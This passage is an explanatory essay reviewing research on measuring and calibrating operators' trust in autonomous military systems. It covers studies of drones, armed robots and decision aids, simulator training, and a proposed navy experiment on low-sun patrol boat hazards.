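Researchers have tried to infer trust from heart rate, sweating, pupil size and brain activity. These signals arrive continuously, so they could reveal a change within seconds, and the operator doesn't have to stop to answer questions. But heart rate can reflect stress without indicating much about trust, as Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) point out in *CRiDiT*. For example, an operator's pulse may rise when a ferry appears, whether or not they trust the boat to avoid it.

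DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, combined methods of measuring trust in Air Combat Evolution, the programme behind the X-62A dogfights. Its 2021 announcement, *Collaborative Air Combat Autonomy Program Makes Strides*, describes flights in an L-29 training jet at the University of Iowa. An evaluation pilot in the rear cockpit worked on a battle-management task. A safety pilot in the front cockpit flew the aircraft by hand, following commands from software, though the software appeared to be flying it directly. Sensors recorded the evaluation pilot's physical responses, and the researchers compared the time that pilot spent on the task with the time spent looking outside to check on the flying.

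This is a clever design because a pilot who looks out of the window to check has less time for the battle, as a pilot with uncrewed wingmen would. But a pilot might also look out from curiosity or to ease nausea, and it is easier to trust software when a colleague's hands are on the controls. The announcement describes how DARPA measured pilots' trust, but it gives no trust figures, so readers can't tell whether that trust matched the software's ability.

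### Soldiers, robots and drones

Most experiments on trust use civilians, but the US Army's research for CaTE, the Pentagon's centre for measuring calibrated trust, used soldiers, mostly from the infantry. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data collected from 114 of them at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top wargame | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with smaller and larger robot forces |
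| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems and watched live drops |
| Virtual battlefield | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Mock battles | 18 | Tried new systems over three weeks, with 11 of them using an armed drone |
| Network trial | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones and 6 trained with an armed four-legged robot |

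The researchers thought that ordinary questionnaires missed what matters in combat, so they wrote one that asked soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy". It included questions about covering fire, staying concealed and not shooting friendly troops. They analysed the answers from three events and found four groups of questions. Three were about following the mission plan, danger, and how the device compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because questions that sounded favourable to trust counted against it. The researchers concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, and blamed some confusing questions, including ones that asked two things at once.

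The live-fire event could have been the most informative. The researchers divided the drone users into three groups, whose drones succeeded to different degrees, and asked about their trust before training, after training and after use. Then all three drones broke. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers using it aligned its sights and finished a round of practice. The published account contains no trust scores from any event, so we can't tell from it whether training or failures changed the soldiers' trust. The researchers were still analysing their recordings.

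An earlier Army experiment, held at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, did produce published scores. Twelve soldiers controlled armed robotic combat vehicles from inside a crewed vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that three of the four robotic-vehicle crews scored between 600 and 685 out of 700 in live-fire gunnery, and the fourth and least experienced crew scored 299. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, operators rated the robotic vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average and gunners rated it at 3.50. Every average rating of the robotic vehicles was below neutral.

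The soldiers could shoot well despite their low trust because they did many tasks by hand, even after substantial training. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about the autonomy. The low trust may have been justified, since the vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults and a speed limit in autonomous mode. To call it undertrust, the researchers would have needed to know how often the autonomy worked. The gunners also rated the self-driving poorly although they hadn't used it, and Brewer and colleagues think they may have picked up the operators' opinion. If so, one sceptical operator could lower a whole crew's ratings, and a commander who collected four bad ratings could be seeing one person's opinion repeated.

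Researchers can track changes in trust better if they ask about it while people work. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) asked 28 people, 11 of them with military service, to use simulated drones to find tornado survivors and deliver supplies. Each person flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight. The software suggested flight paths that alternated between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Participants could press a key at any time to update their trust rating on a scale of 1 to 5.

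The live ratings matched behaviour modestly, with people who reported more trust being more likely to accept suggestions without reading them. Usually, though, participants read the suggestions first, then accepted good ones nearly three times as often as poor ones. Trust ratings had no meaningful correlation with mission performance. Hartzler and colleagues suspect the task was too easy, since people with time to check every suggestion don't need to trust any. Participants also often ignored the prompts to update their ratings until a researcher reminded them. The team also recorded pupil size, heart rate and skin responses, but left those results out of the paper.

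When the suggestions in the first three minutes of a mission were poor, participants accepted good suggestions during the rest of the mission less than half as often as when the early suggestions were good.

### Does evidence change what people do?

The patrol boat's staff could tell operators how reliable the boat is, show its reasoning and uncertainty on the screen, warn them about low sun, or let them practise with failures. Researchers have found that some of these measures raise trust without improving decisions.

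In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures with help from an automated aid. After the students saw the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why it might make mistakes restored their trust and made them rely on it more, including when that wasn't warranted. The explanation was true and gave the students a reason to forgive errors, but it didn't help them spot new ones.

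Operators can judge better when to trust a system if they know how reliable it is in the current case, not just overall. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator into icing conditions with an aid that recommended how to respond. The half who saw the aid's confidence change as they flew stalled less often than the half who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse their response after following a wrong recommendation. Similarly, a warning that detection is poor on the current heading is more useful to the harbour operator than knowing that the boat detects 99 per cent of dinghies, because the warning comes while the operator can still act on it.

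Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to a model's reliability, but did not make the person and the model more accurate together. Knowing that the software is unsure can help people only if they know something it doesn't. The pilots did, because they could feel the aircraft respond to their first choice, but an operator who sees only "confidence 0.31" and a screen full of glare has nothing to add. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, displays of uncertainty and two common types of explanation had no effect on whether people relied on AI appropriately.

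Explanations may instead work by reassuring people. Razin and Alexander describe research suggesting that, unless people are highly motivated to examine an explanation, its mere presence can raise their trust, even if the system's transparency is fake. This would help explain the correlation Atf and Lewis found between explanations and trust.

Raees and Papangelis found better results for designs that make people work harder, such as asking for a second opinion or requiring some thought before a person can accept the advice. But *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026) found that asking people for their own decision before showing them the advice did not reduce overreliance. The harbour staff also couldn't use such a step when the sun is low and the operator is already short of time, though they could use it when planning routes the afternoon before.

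Another proposal is for software to compare trust with trustworthiness as people work. Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that estimates both on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts trustworthiness from trust. It treats a large positive gap as overtrust and responds by warning the user or changing its answers. The gap narrowed in all six cases of overtrust where the chatbot corrected an answer. The design had mostly called for explanations in those cases, so the results count against explanations, the usual remedy, though six cases in 15 sessions are very few. Another limitation is that an observer typed in the evidence about trustworthiness by hand.

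A single figure for the gap between trust and performance can hide the most serious errors. Suppose the boat detects 99 per cent of dinghies in good light and 61 per cent against a low sun. An operator whose trust is 0.8 in both conditions matches the boat's average of 0.8, so the average gap is zero. But that operator undertrusts the boat in good light and badly overtrusts it against a low sun. Ding and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own logs and recommend comparing trust with the underlying evidence instead of with one number.

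Advance warnings did not prevent the crashes in the Volvo experiment, but practice with failures looks more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. This change in behaviour is better evidence than a change in trust score. However, some people still followed wrong advice, and 24 people are too few to show how much the training would help a harbour operator.

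### Starting in a simulator

The US Air Force will have to solve this problem for its uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall thinks simulations and exercises will be key to building operators' trust in the jets, Defense News reports.

Simulators can show pilots more failures than early flights can. If an uncrewed jet makes a serious mistake on one flight in 50, a pilot who trains with it on ten flights has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing one. A pilot who hasn't seen one would go to war without knowing what it looks like. A simulator can produce the mistake early in training and repeat it in different conditions, such as cloud.

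The same Defense News page mentions a National Guardsman who learned in less than an hour to control an autonomous Black Hawk helicopter with a tablet. This is an impressive result for the tablet's designers, but an hour is probably not enough to learn to recognize when the helicopter is about to make an error.

Razin and Alexander suggest using simulation to hand functions over one at a time, starting with small or low-risk tasks, so that operators' expectations grow with their experience. This could also limit what psychologists call contagion, in which a failure in one function lowers trust in unrelated ones. A pilot who has learned to judge a jet's formation flying and missile evasion separately has less reason to lose trust in either after one bad landing.

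The result in Hartzler and colleagues' drone missions suggests that operators who meet failures first may reject good advice later, so instructors might begin training with typical performance and introduce failures once people know what normal looks like. Nobody has tested that order on these jets. Pilots who train in a simulator also calibrate their trust to the simulator's version of the aircraft, so instructors should measure overreliance and underreliance again during the first real flights.

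### Is trust the wrong target?

Some researchers now think their field should stop concentrating on trust. According to the University of Zurich's *Paper accepted at AlpCHI'26* page, Patricia Kahr and Abraham Bernstein argue in their 2026 conference paper, "Enough With Trust!", that trust has become a default measure that researchers often misinterpret and that gives a narrow view of what makes an interaction successful. Raees and Papangelis recommend that researchers who want to know whether people use AI well measure correct and incorrect reliance directly. They reason that people can report high trust in software simply because it agrees with them, and can rely heavily on software they distrust when they have no alternative. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, also found that people's attitudes and behaviour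 diverged, and want designers to aim for calibrated trust rather than maximum trust.

The evidence for this comes mostly from low-stakes tasks. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, many of them online workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. A soldier deciding whether to walk in front of an armed robot may behave differently from someone paid to rate advice on a screen.

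Razin and Alexander had already answered people who doubt that trust is measurable or worth measuring. They point to the consequences of ignoring it, with the Patriot as their main example, and recommend combining surveys with measures of behaviour and physical responses. Surveys can also explain why operators behave as they do, whereas a log would have shown only that the SWORDS robot stayed unused in Iraq. Surveys are also possible before the machine has done anything, when there are no decisions to score.

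In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) make a different objection, which also applies to reliance formulas. Calibration presupposes that somebody knows which advice was right. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail who asks an AI for the shortest path. The AI answers correctly and the hiker takes that path, but it has no shelter from a storm, and the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. By the formulas, the hiker relied on the AI appropriately. The mistake was to ask about distance when it might have been better to wait or turn back. Benk and Sokol think AI should help people work out which question to ask in such cases, and that researchers should judge how people decide as well as how things turn out. They admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's decision a success.

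Much of the harbour operator's work involves questions with a right answer, such as whether there is a dinghy ahead, so reliance measures suit it well. The commander's decision about whether the patrol should sail on a night when fishing families are out late is closer to the hiker's problem. Counting accepted recommendations would not show whether that decision was a good one. For the operator, the staff should measure reliance first and, when it is wrong, use a short questionnaire to find out why.

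### Trust before and after risk management

Risk management should affect trust because it produces a list of named hazards and limits. But none of these military studies measured operators' trust before and after a unit carried it out. The CaTE researchers instead asked soldiers about their trust before and after training. If anyone has made the comparison for risk management, it hasn't become part of the public case for using it. The claim that risk management helps people trust autonomous systems appropriately is therefore plausible but untested.

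The routine can change an operator's trust directly only if the operator sees the result, so a worksheet that stays in the planning office has no direct effect. The routine's controls might still affect trust indirectly, because an operator will get fewer bad surprises from a boat that never sails in low sun.

A test would not be expensive. The navy could put operators through simulated patrols and score their overreliance in low sun and their underreliance in open water. Half would then go through the boat's hazards and controls with the staff while the other half spent the same time on the boat's manual, and everyone would repeat the patrols. If each operator faced ten wrong recommendations, the navy would need roughly 32 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50 to 25 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and allowing for differences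 in how trusting operators are. That is only slightly more than took part in the Army's virtual battlefield.

The scores in open water would matter as much as those at dusk. If overreliance fell in low sun but underreliance rose by a similar amount in good light, the worksheet would only have made the operators warier of the boat in general.
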